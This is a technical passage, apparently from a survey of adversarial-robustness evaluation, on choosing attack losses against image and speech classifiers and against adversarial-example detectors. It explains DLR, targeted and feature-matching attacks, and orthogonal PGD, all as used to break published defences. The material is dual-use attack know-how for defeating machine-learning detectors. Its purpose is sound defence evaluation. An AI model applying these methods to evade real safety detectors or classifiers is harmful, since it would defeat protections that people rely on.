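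The margin loss still grows with the logits, so multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the loss by 100. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt this loss too. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = ((highest z_i among i ≠ y) − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ is the highest logit of all and z₍₃₎ the third highest. If the right class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 gives −200/400, which is again −0.5, and adding a constant to all three changes nothing.

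The denominator uses the third logit because the second would make the loss useless. For any correctly classified input, the ratio would be exactly −1, with no gradient to follow. The targeted version has the same problem if the target happens to be in third place, so it uses the average of the third and fourth logits:

DLR_t(x, y) = (z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

Croce and Hein tested the untargeted losses on 43 models trained for robustness under the L∞ norm, using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. After the attack, the models' average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Across all the versions of PGD they tried, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single model, but never more than 5 points better. For models trained for the L2 norm, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

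Changing the loss also strengthened the attack more than changing the search method. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84%, so Auto-PGD's automatic step sizes gained less than one point, while switching from cross-entropy to DLR gained more than five. However, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that Auto-PGD often performs no better than fixed-step PGD, and sometimes worse.

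Cross-entropy is still useful against defences that make random choices. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such defences, cross-entropy reduced accuracy further than DLR did, in one case to 7.19% rather than 12.63%. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the right class after the first mistake, so the model is more likely to repeat the mistake when the random choices change.

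*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) has a clear example of cross-entropy failing. The paper used Auto-PGD with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. At that budget, robust accuracy should be zero for any model that gives different answers to different images. On one model, CaiT-C, the attack with cross-entropy did not bring robust accuracy down to 0% even after extensive tuning, so the paper switched to DLR.

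### The Max-Mahalanobis defence

Dividing the logits was enough to break distillation, but it isn't a general cure. Tianyu Pang, who had also worked on Mixup Inference, and other colleagues proposed a defence that changes the training loss. Each class i has a fixed centre μ_i, and a network g converts an image into a list of numbers, its features. Training moves the features of each image towards the centre of its class. The defended model then chooses the nearest centre:

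f(x) = the class i with the smallest ‖g(x) − μ_i‖.

The original evaluation treated the negative distances, −‖g(x) − μ_i‖, as logits and attacked them with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest of these values was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, much as in a distilled network. Dividing them by a large constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. This small improvement worried them because rescaling the logits should not make a sound attack stronger.

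One likely reason that rescaling didn't do more is that it makes the probabilities nearly equal. The cross-entropy gradient then pulls the features towards all nine wrong centres at once, and these pulls partly cancel. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class t at a time and maximised

L(x′, t) = −‖g(x′) − μ_t‖².

The gradient of this loss with respect to the features points directly towards μ_t and shrinks only as the features approach it. If their distance from μ_t is less than half the smallest distance between any two centres, μ_t must be the nearest centre, so a high enough loss guarantees success. Repeating the attack for each wrong class reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

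Croce and Hein got a similar result without writing a loss for this defence. The table compares the cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses, both used in Auto-PGD, on four CIFAR-10 models. The DLR attack ran once for each of nine target classes and the cross-entropy attack ran only once, so part of the difference comes from the extra runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
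| Max-Mahalanobis | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.50% |
| Model by Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% |

The extra runs can't account for the result in the first row, since untargeted DLR with five restarts already left only 0.49%. Croce and Hein also looked at the gradients for the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The choice of loss makes little difference in the last row, where the model has no unusual logits to interfere with the search.

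### When a higher loss is not a stronger attack

At a minimum, an attack loss should give every successful input a higher value than every unsuccessful one. The margin loss and DLR both do this for an ordinary classifier, but DLR can also rise when the input is no closer to being misclassified. If the correct class has the highest logit and logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 5, 3 and −3, the DLR loss rises from −0.5 to −0.25 even though the gap between the top two logits is still 2.

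With three or more classes, cross-entropy can be higher for an image the model classifies correctly than for one it misclassifies. Suppose the model gives one altered image a probability of 0.40 for the right class and 0.30 for each of two wrong classes. It classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 0.92. If it gives another altered image 0.45 for the right class and 0.55 for one wrong class, it misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who keeps the image with the higher loss therefore discards the adversarial example. With ten classes, the model is always right when the loss is below 0.69 and always wrong when it is above 2.30. Between these values, the model may be right or wrong.

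*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* constructs a case where maximising cross-entropy fails to find an adversarial example that exists. The attacker may move the input point (0, −1) by a distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest after a move of (0, 0.8), which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Maximising the margin instead gives a diagonal move of the same length, which produces an adversarial example.

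Averaging cross-entropy over many images loses more information. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the average loss during 20-step PGD attacks on two adversarially trained models. The final values differed by only 0.052, and the paper concludes that average loss does not reliably separate models of different robustness. An evaluator can use a loss curve to check whether the search is progressing, but has to count errors to measure robustness.

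### Asymmetrical adversarial training

Inconsistency is harder to notice when the defence has more parts. Asymmetrical adversarial training, by Yin and colleagues, uses a separate detector for each class. The detector for class i gives an input a score h_i(x). For a training image of class y, training raises h_y on the unaltered image and lowers the highest score that each other detector gives to any altered version within the budget. Yin and colleagues combine the detectors in two ways:

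- The integrated classifier uses an ordinary network to predict a class, then rejects the input if the detector for that class gives it a score below a threshold.
- The generative classifier predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if even that score is below the threshold.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to survive. It was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and its designers had written an adaptive attack for the full system. The fault was in the attack loss. For the generative classifier, they had maximised the highest score among the wrong detectors:

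L(x′, y) = highest h_i(x′) among i ≠ y.

Suppose the detector for the correct class gives an image a score of 2, and the highest score from any other detector is 1. Altering the image raises these scores to 5 and 4. The loss, which here is the highest wrong-class score, has risen from 1 to 4, but the correct class still leads by 1, so the model's prediction is unchanged. Even with no limit on how much the image can change, an attacker could keep raising the loss this way and never cause an error.

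The attack on the integrated classifier had a related problem. It first maximised the margin loss until the ordinary network made a mistake, then switched to maximising the same highest wrong score. But if the network predicts "truck", only the truck detector affects whether the image is accepted, so raising the ship detector's score uses up the perturbation budget without getting the image accepted.

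An obvious correction is to maximise the score of whichever detector matches the current prediction. Tramèr and colleagues disliked this because the prediction may switch from truck to ship partway through, which wastes the work done on the truck detector. They fixed a target class t in advance and used a loss with two stages:

L(x′, t) = M_t(x′) while M_t(x′) < κ, and h_t(x′) otherwise.

Here M_t is the targeted margin of the ordinary network. The small positive constant κ keeps the mistake from being too fragile. Beyond that point, making the network more confident has no value, because the defence never checks its confidence. For the generative classifier, the same formula applies with detector scores in place of logits:

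M_t(x′) = h_t(x′) − (highest h_i(x′) among i ≠ t).

In the example, this margin stays at −1 when the scores change from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, so the change no longer counts as progress for the attack.

With 100 steps of PGD for each wrong class, a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the new attack lowered the integrated classifier's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The generative classifier's fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. That classifier's training never required the correct class's detector to keep a high score on altered images. The original attack loss didn't reward lowering that score, so it could not expose this weakness.

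Doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought a much stronger attack was unlikely.

### One wrong class at a time

A multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn. It often beats a single untargeted attack because the wrong class with the highest initial score may not be the easiest to reach.

Suppose class A's score starts 1 below the right class's and class B's starts 3 below it. Within the budget, the attacker can raise A's score relative to the right class's by at most 0.8, and B's by at most 4. The gradient of the untargeted margin loss initially depends on A but not B, so the search may get stuck with A still 0.2 short. The loss for an attack targeting B doesn't depend on A's early lead, so that attack can finish with B 1 ahead of the right class. Random restarts may also reach B, but only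 by chance.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted DLR with five restarts against targeted DLR with nine target classes. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was often 1 to 3 percentage points, but on one CIFAR-10 model accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, because it used nine runs and the untargeted attack used five. On MNIST, the targeted attack did better on only two of nine models.

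Running a targeted attack for every wrong class takes a lot of compute on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein reduce this by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, and they use this version in AutoAttack. It can miss a lower-ranked class that the attack could have reached.

Targeted losses are also easier to write correctly. An untargeted loss for a complicated defence has to account for every way the model could be wrong, including which detector matters in each case. A targeted loss only has to make the target class t score highest and get the input past one detector.

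### An inconsistent loss that worked

EMPIR, a defence by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote among three networks. For CIFAR-10, one network has full numerical precision and the other two store their weights and internal values with 2 or 4 bits. To make the model wrong, an attacker needs only two networks to choose the same wrong class.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest loss they could think of, cross-entropy on the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew that this loss was inconsistent, meaning that an input with a higher loss could be classified correctly while one with a lower loss was misclassified. Suppose there are two classes and the networks give the right class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92, but the right class wins the vote by two to one. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 1, the average is 0.63 and the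 loss is only 0.46, but the right class loses the vote.

The attack still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps at a budget of 0.1, more than three times as large.

These successes are valid even with an inconsistent loss, because the evaluator checks each altered image against the real majority vote. The loss's faults matter only for images on which the attack fails, and there were very few here. It therefore makes sense to try a simple loss first and work on consistency if the attack fails on many images. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a consistent loss would reduce the remaining 1.5% to zero.

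## How can one loss fool a classifier and its detector together?

To beat a detector as well as a classifier, the attacker needs an altered input that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. A gradient search optimizes one quantity at a time, so the attacker usually has to combine both conditions into a single loss. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner built such losses for a range of very different detectors, and no single method worked for all of them.

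### The ten detectors

The detectors came from the first seven papers to propose ways of recognising adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attackers with no, partial or perfect knowledge of the detector. They always used their own attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong class, and reported the average L2 distance between original and altered images. Without a detector, the average was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on one of their CIFAR-10 networks.

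| What the defence uses | Attacker who ignores it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST: detects 98.5% | MNIST: distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A second network that reads the image | MNIST: detects 98% | MNIST: from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: detects 81%, wrongly rejects 28% | CIFAR-10: from 0.169 to 0.227 |
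| Unusual values in an image's late principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attack changes only early components |
| A classifier that sees only early principal components | No separate test | MNIST: less robust than almost any undefended convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | MNIST: first stage detects 62%, wrongly rejects 37% | Already defeated |
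| A statistical test on a whole set of images | Misses sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Already defeated |
| Density of values in the final hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement between random copies of the classifier | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: from 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10: about five times larger, to 1.1 |
| Blurring the image | Corrects 80% of low-confidence attacks | Distance does not rise |

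Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The detector that compares random copies doesn't fit neatly into these groups, because it forced the attacker to make much larger changes on CIFAR-10 too. Carlini and Wagner call it the only detector they did not completely break, although the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged to a person.

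Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the original researchers had not released code. Some of the poor detection rates could reflect poor copies, and they say that the detector that reads the classifier's inner layers was very hard to train. Their copy of that detector caught 99% of adversarial examples from simpler attacks, as the original had, so the drop to 81% against a stronger attack probably isn't due only to a bad rebuild.

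The detector based on late principal components worked on MNIST because of a quirk of the dataset: the digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are almost always zero. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the training images to those that vary least. Because the border pixels rarely vary, the last patterns consist mostly of them. An ordinary attack makes some of these pixels slightly positive, and the detector picks this up. An attacker who knows this can leave them unchanged, which restricts the permitted changes but doesn't require a second loss term.

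### An extra class for adversarial images

An attack on the first defence in the table also needs no new loss. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier itself to put adversarial images in an extra class. A targeted attack on this network already tries to make an ordinary class score higher than all the others, including the extra one. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every attempt.

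Zhitao Gong and colleagues kept the classifier as it was and trained a separate network to tell images from adversarial versions of them. Let D(x) be this network's logit, which is positive when it rejects x, and let z₁ to z_N be the classifier's logits. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one classifier with N + 1 classes:

G_i(x) = z_i(x) for each ordinary class i,

G_{N+1}(x) = (1 + D(x)) · (highest z_j(x)).

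The extra class scores highest when D is positive, and the class the classifier predicts scores highest when D is negative. The attacker can then run the usual targeted attack with G in place of the logits.

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, where A is correct and B is the target. Partway through the attack the logits are 5, 8 and 1, so the classifier already outputs B, but the detector's logit is 0.5. The extra class scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, and the target's margin is 8 − 12 = −4. If the attack lowers the detector's logit to −0.1 and the other logits don't move, the extra class drops to 7.2 and the margin becomes 0.8, so the image now fools both networks.

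The margin depends only on B's closest rival. If the detector's logit fell to −0.9, the extra class would score 0.8 and the closest rival would be A, with a margin of 3. Lowering the detector's logit further would not increase the margin, so the loss would no longer push the search to change the input to fool the detector.

The formula works only if the classifier's highest logit is positive. If that logit is −2 and the detector's is 0.5, the extra class scores −3 and loses, even though the detector rejects the image. The attacker can avoid this by adding a large constant to all the classifier's logits, which doesn't change its answer.

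An attacker could express the same rule in other ways, such as by using the detector's probability of rejection instead of its logit. Carlini and Wagner chose the logit version because it is close to linear. As in their earlier comparison of attack losses, the gradient of a loss built on probabilities would vary too much for one weight to suit the whole search. Multiplying D by the highest logit also makes the gradient of G vary, but much less than a probability would.

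The attack on G succeeded every time against Gong and colleagues' detector. On MNIST, the changes were a little over 10% larger than without the detector, and on CIFAR-10 they were less than 5% larger. The same function also defeated the detector for inner layers, with changes that were 34% larger but still invisible.

### A penalty for being detected

Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that checks whether an image resembles the training images of the class it has been given. It takes the values h(x) from the network's final hidden layer and computes a density:

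density(x) = average over training images s of class t of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²),

where t is the class the network assigns to x, and σ sets how quickly resemblance fades with distance. (Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip, since distant images would then count most.) A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the average, and one at 3σ contributes about 0.0001. The detector rejects x if the density is below a threshold.

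Carlini and Wagner left the classifier's loss as it was and added a penalty for low density,

P(x′) = max(−log density(x′) − m, 0),

where m is the median of −log density over the training images. If m is 4 and the altered image has a value of 10, the penalty is 6. At any value below 4 the penalty is zero, because the image already has a higher density than half the training set. Rewritten as a maximisation, the full attack is

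maximise M_t(x′) − P(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖²,

with the targeted margin M_t capped as in their earlier attack.

The attack ran in two phases. The first ignored the detector and searched for an image that the classifier assigned to the target class. The detector usually rejected this image, so the second phase started from it and searched again with the detector penalty added to the loss. Separating the phases allowed each to use a different weight on distance.

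The attack worked on MNIST, but the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, and people begin to notice changes of that size. On CIFAR-10 the attacker didn't need the penalty. Carlini and Wagner found that the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the original test image 80% of the time.

The attacker also doesn't need the defender's data. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the density from 100 random training images, less than 5% of the total. They then gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the remaining 5%, and the attack succeeded with changes of the same size.

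### Averaging the loss over random copies

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The detector runs the network 30 times on the same image, each time with different parts switched off, and measures how much the output probabilities F_r(x) vary:

U(x) = (average of ‖F_r(x)‖²) − ‖average of F_r(x)‖².

If all 30 runs give the same probabilities, U is zero. The detector rejects an image when U exceeds a threshold, which Carlini and Wagner set at 0.02 in a test on MNIST. This threshold is quite strict, because U is already 0.064 if 29 runs give the target class a probability of 1 and one run gives another class a probability of 1.

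Carlini and Wagner first reused the merged classifier, with U(x) minus the threshold in place of the detector's logit. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. They attribute this to the probabilities inside U, which bring back the problem of widely varying gradients.

Their second attempt dropped the detector from the loss. They fixed K sets of random choices, which gave K ordinary networks, and maximised the average of the targeted margins:

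L(x′, t) = average of M_t(x′) over the K networks.

If the altered image fools all the sampled networks, it will probably fool a new one too, and then the 30 runs agree. Averaging over a defence's random choices like this is the idea behind expectation over transformation. The attack got past the detector on 98% of attempts.

The averaged loss is not strictly consistent. Suppose half the runs give two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other half give them 0.9 and 0.1. Every run predicts the same class, but U is 0.045 and the detector rejects the image. The attacker therefore wants every run to give the wrong class a high probability. Raising the cap on each margin can help, but it requires a larger change to the image.

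The need to fool many networks also explains why this detector held up better than the others. An attacker who knows everything except the random choices has to find an image that works on networks they haven't seen, much like an attacker who has only a substitute model. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained a second network on different data, and 90% of their adversarial examples fooled it too. Increasing the average distance by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%. They regard the defence as a success because it made the white-box attack almost as hard as the attack with partial knowledge.

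### When one goal gets in the way of the other

In slides for a talk on the study, Carlini and Wagner give the general recipe as adding a detector loss to the classifier loss. The simplest version, an uncapped sum, can favour an image that fools only one of the two models. Suppose the attacker maximises the sum, and each loss is positive when the attack fools the corresponding model. An image with a classifier loss of −1 and a detector loss of 6 scores 5, which is higher than the 2 scored by an image that fools both with losses of 1 and 1. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste", because the attack on the first image used up its budget on a detector it had already fooled.

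The caps in Carlini and Wagner's losses prevent this kind of waste, but researchers still use uncapped sums. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a new detector, tests it with a PGD attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with no adjustable weight between them. If the detector withstands this attack, a reader can't tell whether the detector is robust or the two terms were badly balanced.

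An attacker can add a weight λ to one term of the loss, but as Bryniarski and colleagues point out, its value has to work at both the start and the end of the search. Near the original image, the detector accepts the input, and the attack mostly needs to change the classifier's output. Later, the classifier may be wrong while the detector flags the input. In the worst case, no fixed λ works at both stages, and the attacker has to change it partway through.

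Sometimes the goals are badly chosen, and changing λ can't fix the conflict between them. This could happen with Temporal Dependency, a defence by Yang and colleagues for speech-to-text systems. The detector transcribes a whole recording and, separately, its opening part. It then counts the letters that would have to be inserted, deleted or changed to make the separate transcription match the beginning of the full one, and rejects the recording if there are too many.

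Yang and colleagues tested an attack with two loss terms. One pulled the full transcription towards a target phrase, and the other pulled the transcription of the opening part towards the beginning of that phrase. The attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker with no limit can drown out the original recording, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the evaluation contained an error. They at first suspected the single weight that controlled both terms, but could not confirm the cause because they had no access to the attack's code.

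When Tramèr and colleagues wrote the attack themselves, they kept the single weight and the attack worked. Suppose the target phrase is "open the door" and the system currently transcribes the audio as "when it rains". They aimed the opening part at "open t" from the start, since the full transcription would end up there anyway. An attacker could instead try to make the two transcriptions agree by pulling the opening part towards "when i", the beginning of the current output. But the loss term for the full transcription pulls the same stretch of sound towards "open t", so progress on either term would undo progress on the other.

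The hardest version of the defence chooses the length of the opening part at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. The attack targeted lengths of 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time and also worked for lengths in between. Every attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector. The median change was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the system without the detector.

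### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues get rid of the weight altogether. Let A be the classifier's attack loss, which rises as the target class t becomes more likely, and let B be the detector's score with its sign reversed, so that the attacker wants both to rise. Write a and b for their gradients with respect to the input. Selective PGD uses only one gradient at each step:

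- If the classifier does not yet answer t, step along a.
- If it does, step along b.

The search takes no steps to make the classifier more confident than necessary. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step along the detector's gradient, b, can push the image back to its original class, and the next step along the classifier's gradient, a, can make the detector flag the image again.

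Orthogonal PGD first removes from each gradient the part that would affect the other loss:

- If the classifier does not yet answer t, step along a − (a·b / b·b) b.
- If it does, step along b − (a·b / a·a) a.

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. (Bryniarski and colleagues' printed formula reverses the usual projection subscripts, but their text describes the version given here.) *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) uses the same projection to train one network on several tasks, but only when the gradients conflict (a·b is negative).

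Suppose an input has only two values, and the gradients of the classifier's and detector's losses are a = (2, 1) and b = (−20, 10). The detector's gradient is ten times as long as (−2, 1), perhaps only because of how its designers scaled the score. A small step changes each loss in proportion to the dot product of the step's direction and that loss's gradient.

| Direction of the step | Change in A | Change in B |
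|---|---|---|
| a = (2, 1) | 5 | −30 |
| a + b = (−18, 11) | −25 | 470 |
| a with the part along b removed = (0.8, 1.6) | 3.2 | 0 |

The plain sum makes the classifier's loss A worse because the detector's long gradient b dominates it. The orthogonal step still improves A and leaves the detector's loss B unchanged. This step depends on b's direction but not its length, so it would be the same if b were (−2, 1). Selective PGD alternates between the two gradients instead. If its steps have equal length, each step along b undoes 60% of what a step along the classifier's gradient a gained.

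Orthogonal steps can't resolve the conflict when a and b point in exactly opposite directions, because removing the shared part leaves no direction to step in. The usual L∞ version of PGD would also break the orthogonality, because it keeps only the signs of the gradient. For example, it turns (0.8, 1.6) into (1, 1), and a step in that direction lowers B. Bryniarski and colleagues write their updates without the sign.

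They tested both methods on four previously unbroken detectors. The Honeypot defence plants patterns in the network during training, meant to lure gradient searches towards perturbations the detector recognises. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on the network's internal values. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier given a transformed image. The last detector adapts steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in pictures, and examines differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded at an L∞ budget of 0.01, with detectors set to reject either 5% or 50% of unaltered images.

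| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis (ImageNet) | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

At the more common budget of 0.031, and with 5% of unaltered images rejected, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Most of the attacks still succeeded more than half the time even when the detector rejected half of all unaltered images, which would make it useless in practice.

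These results leave little doubt that the four detectors fail. They are weaker evidence of how much the new step rules contribute, because the comparison is with the original evaluations rather than a carefully tuned weighted sum. Neither rule is always better. Orthogonal steps did much worse on Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, possibly because the rule removes the shared part of the gradients even when it would have helped both losses. An evaluator can easily run both rules and combine the results image by image. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

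Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, use attacks of this kind for defence. They leave the classifier unchanged and train the detector on images optimised to fool both networks, and they report much better detection of adaptive attacks on three image datasets. Their selective loss, which differs slightly from the original, includes the classifier's term while the classifier is right and the detector's term while the detector rejects the image, so both terms are active when the attack has fooled neither network. This avoids optimising for a condition the attack has already met, but the two terms must again be balanced when both are active.

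All these methods also need a usable gradient from the detector. The steganalysis detector counts rounded pixel differences, and neither this step nor the original final stage is differentiable. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting with a smooth approximation and the final stage with a small neural network, so their result applies to the pixel statistics rather than to the exact published detector. An attacker who can't find a smooth approximation may do better with feature matching, which needs no formula for the detector's rule.

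## What if the detector's rule is hard to write into a loss?

Some detector rules are hard to put into a merged loss or a penalty, such as counting how many steps an attack takes or passing the input through several networks and combining the results. The attacker can often leave the rule out of the loss by changing the input until the network's internal values look like those of a normal image from another class.

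### Feature matching

Let h(x) be the values that some layer of the network computes for an input x. The attacker picks an unaltered image x_t that the defended model accepts and assigns to a wrong class t, then searches within the budget to maximise

L(x′) = −‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖².

The maximum is zero, reached when the two sets of values are identical. Anything the defence computes from them is then identical too, including the predicted class, the confidence and any test statistic. Since the defended model accepts x_t as class t, it must also accept x′ as class t. The method works against any detector that depends on the input only through h. Tramèr and colleagues credit it to Sabour and colleagues.

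Suppose a network gives the original image logits of 9, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. An ordinary attack targeting the second class might end at −20, 40 and −5, which misclassifies the image but is unlike anything a normal image produces. If x_t has logits of 1, 8 and 2, an attack that tries to match them might end at 1.2, 7.7 and 2.1. The match is not exact, so the attacker still has to test the result against the whole defence.

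If the attacker matches a later layer than the one the detector reads, the detector may still find something unusual. Matching too early a layer is also a mistake, since at the extreme it means matching the pixels of x_t, which the budget rules out. A sensible choice is the last layer that every part of the defence depends on.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an input and measures how the logits change. They expected noise to have little effect on a natural image but to push an adversarial example back towards its true class. If y is the class the model predicts and i is any other class, the statistic is

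D_i(x) = average over noise δ of [(z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)) − (z_i(x) − z_y(x))].

The detector rejects x if D_i(x) exceeds a threshold for any i. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 99% of adversarial examples from standard PGD on CIFAR-10, with under 1% false positives.

Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two terms, D_i(x) = s₁ + s₂:

s₁ = average over δ of (z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)),

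s₂ = z_y(x) − z_i(x).

The noise-sensitivity term s₁ is high when noise makes the model favour class i. The confidence term s₂ measures how far the predicted class leads without noise. We can illustrate how different attacks fare using invented numbers and a threshold of 2.

| Input | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
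| Smallest-change attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Logits matched, with and without noise | 8 | 7 | 1 |

PGD keeps raising its loss after the model has misclassified the image, so it produces abnormally high confidence and fails on s₂. An attack that looks for the smallest change, like Carlini and Wagner's, stops just across the decision boundary. The model's confidence is then low, but a little noise pushes the image back across the boundary, so the attack fails on s₁.

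Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with its loss averaged over the noise (expectation over transformation), and the detector still caught most of the resulting adversarial examples. Averaging lowers s₁, but the loss still rewards high confidence. The attack needed both a different objective and a way to handle the randomness.

Tramèr and colleagues matched the logits of an arbitrary normal image from another class. They used a budget of 8/255 on a wide network for which the original paper claimed a 71.4% detection rate. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. A version of the detector that combines ten kinds of noise and needs thousands of noisy copies of each image caught 10%. It did worse because more tests mean more chances of a false alarm, so each threshold has to be looser.

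Plain logit matching fixes s₂ but does not directly control s₁, which depends on the logits of noisy copies. It probably still mostly worked because confidence and resistance to noise tend to go together. In logistic regression, both follow from the distance to the decision boundary. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects normal images.

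Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed a very similar attack. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught at most 2.2% of their examples, fewer than it would have caught by rejecting 5% of inputs at random. The attack also evaded the detector after it was retrained. In their tests, the detector still often caught noise-averaged attacks that didn't use matching, which supports the view that matching was the main reason the attack succeeded.

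### A generative classifier with four score terms

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed a much more complicated defence, which Tramèr and colleagues also attacked. For each class k, an encoder network turns the input into a probability distribution q, and the defence draws ten random vectors η from it. One decoder network reconstructs the input from η and another predicts the label. Each draw gets a score with four terms:

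score = −(reconstruction error) − (cross-entropy of the predicted label against k) + log p(η) − log q(η),

where p is a fixed normal distribution. The logit for class k is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over the draws. A detector then compares the class probabilities with the average for training images of the predicted class, and rejects the input if the two differ too much. It measures the difference by KL divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions.

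More PGD steps and more random draws did not help Tramèr and colleagues at first. Random changes were surprisingly effective, reducing accuracy on MNIST to below 50% after a few thousand tries per image. This worked because the defence was random and misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the model made a mistake.

The attackers compared the four score terms across classes to find adversarial examples that worked more reliably. Only the label cross-entropy varied much. A term that is nearly the same for every class has little effect on which class scores highest, so they ignored the other three. They ran PGD on the cross-entropy term with 100 draws instead of ten, which made the search less dependent on particular draws. This brought accuracy below 5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

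The attack did not account for the detector, yet the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST examples and 10% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Lowering the KL divergence directly didn't work, and it was slow because it required the scores of all the classes. Matching the label decoder's output to its output for a normal image from another class succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and colleagues then noticed an easier target. On CIFAR-10, the defence doesn't work on pixels but on features Φ(x) from an existing image network called VGG. The encoder, both decoders, the random draws and the detector all come after this step. The attack

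maximise −‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

succeeded 100% of the time, even though its loss contained none of the defence's four score terms and no detector statistic.

On MNIST, the attacks produced examples that each worked with 90% probability. This may be close to the best possible, because the defence also fails on about 10% of runs with a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues then fixed the random draws, and this didn't affect the model's accuracy. With the draws fixed, they reached 100% success using PGD on the cross-entropy term alone, stopping each search as soon as the altered image also got past the detector.

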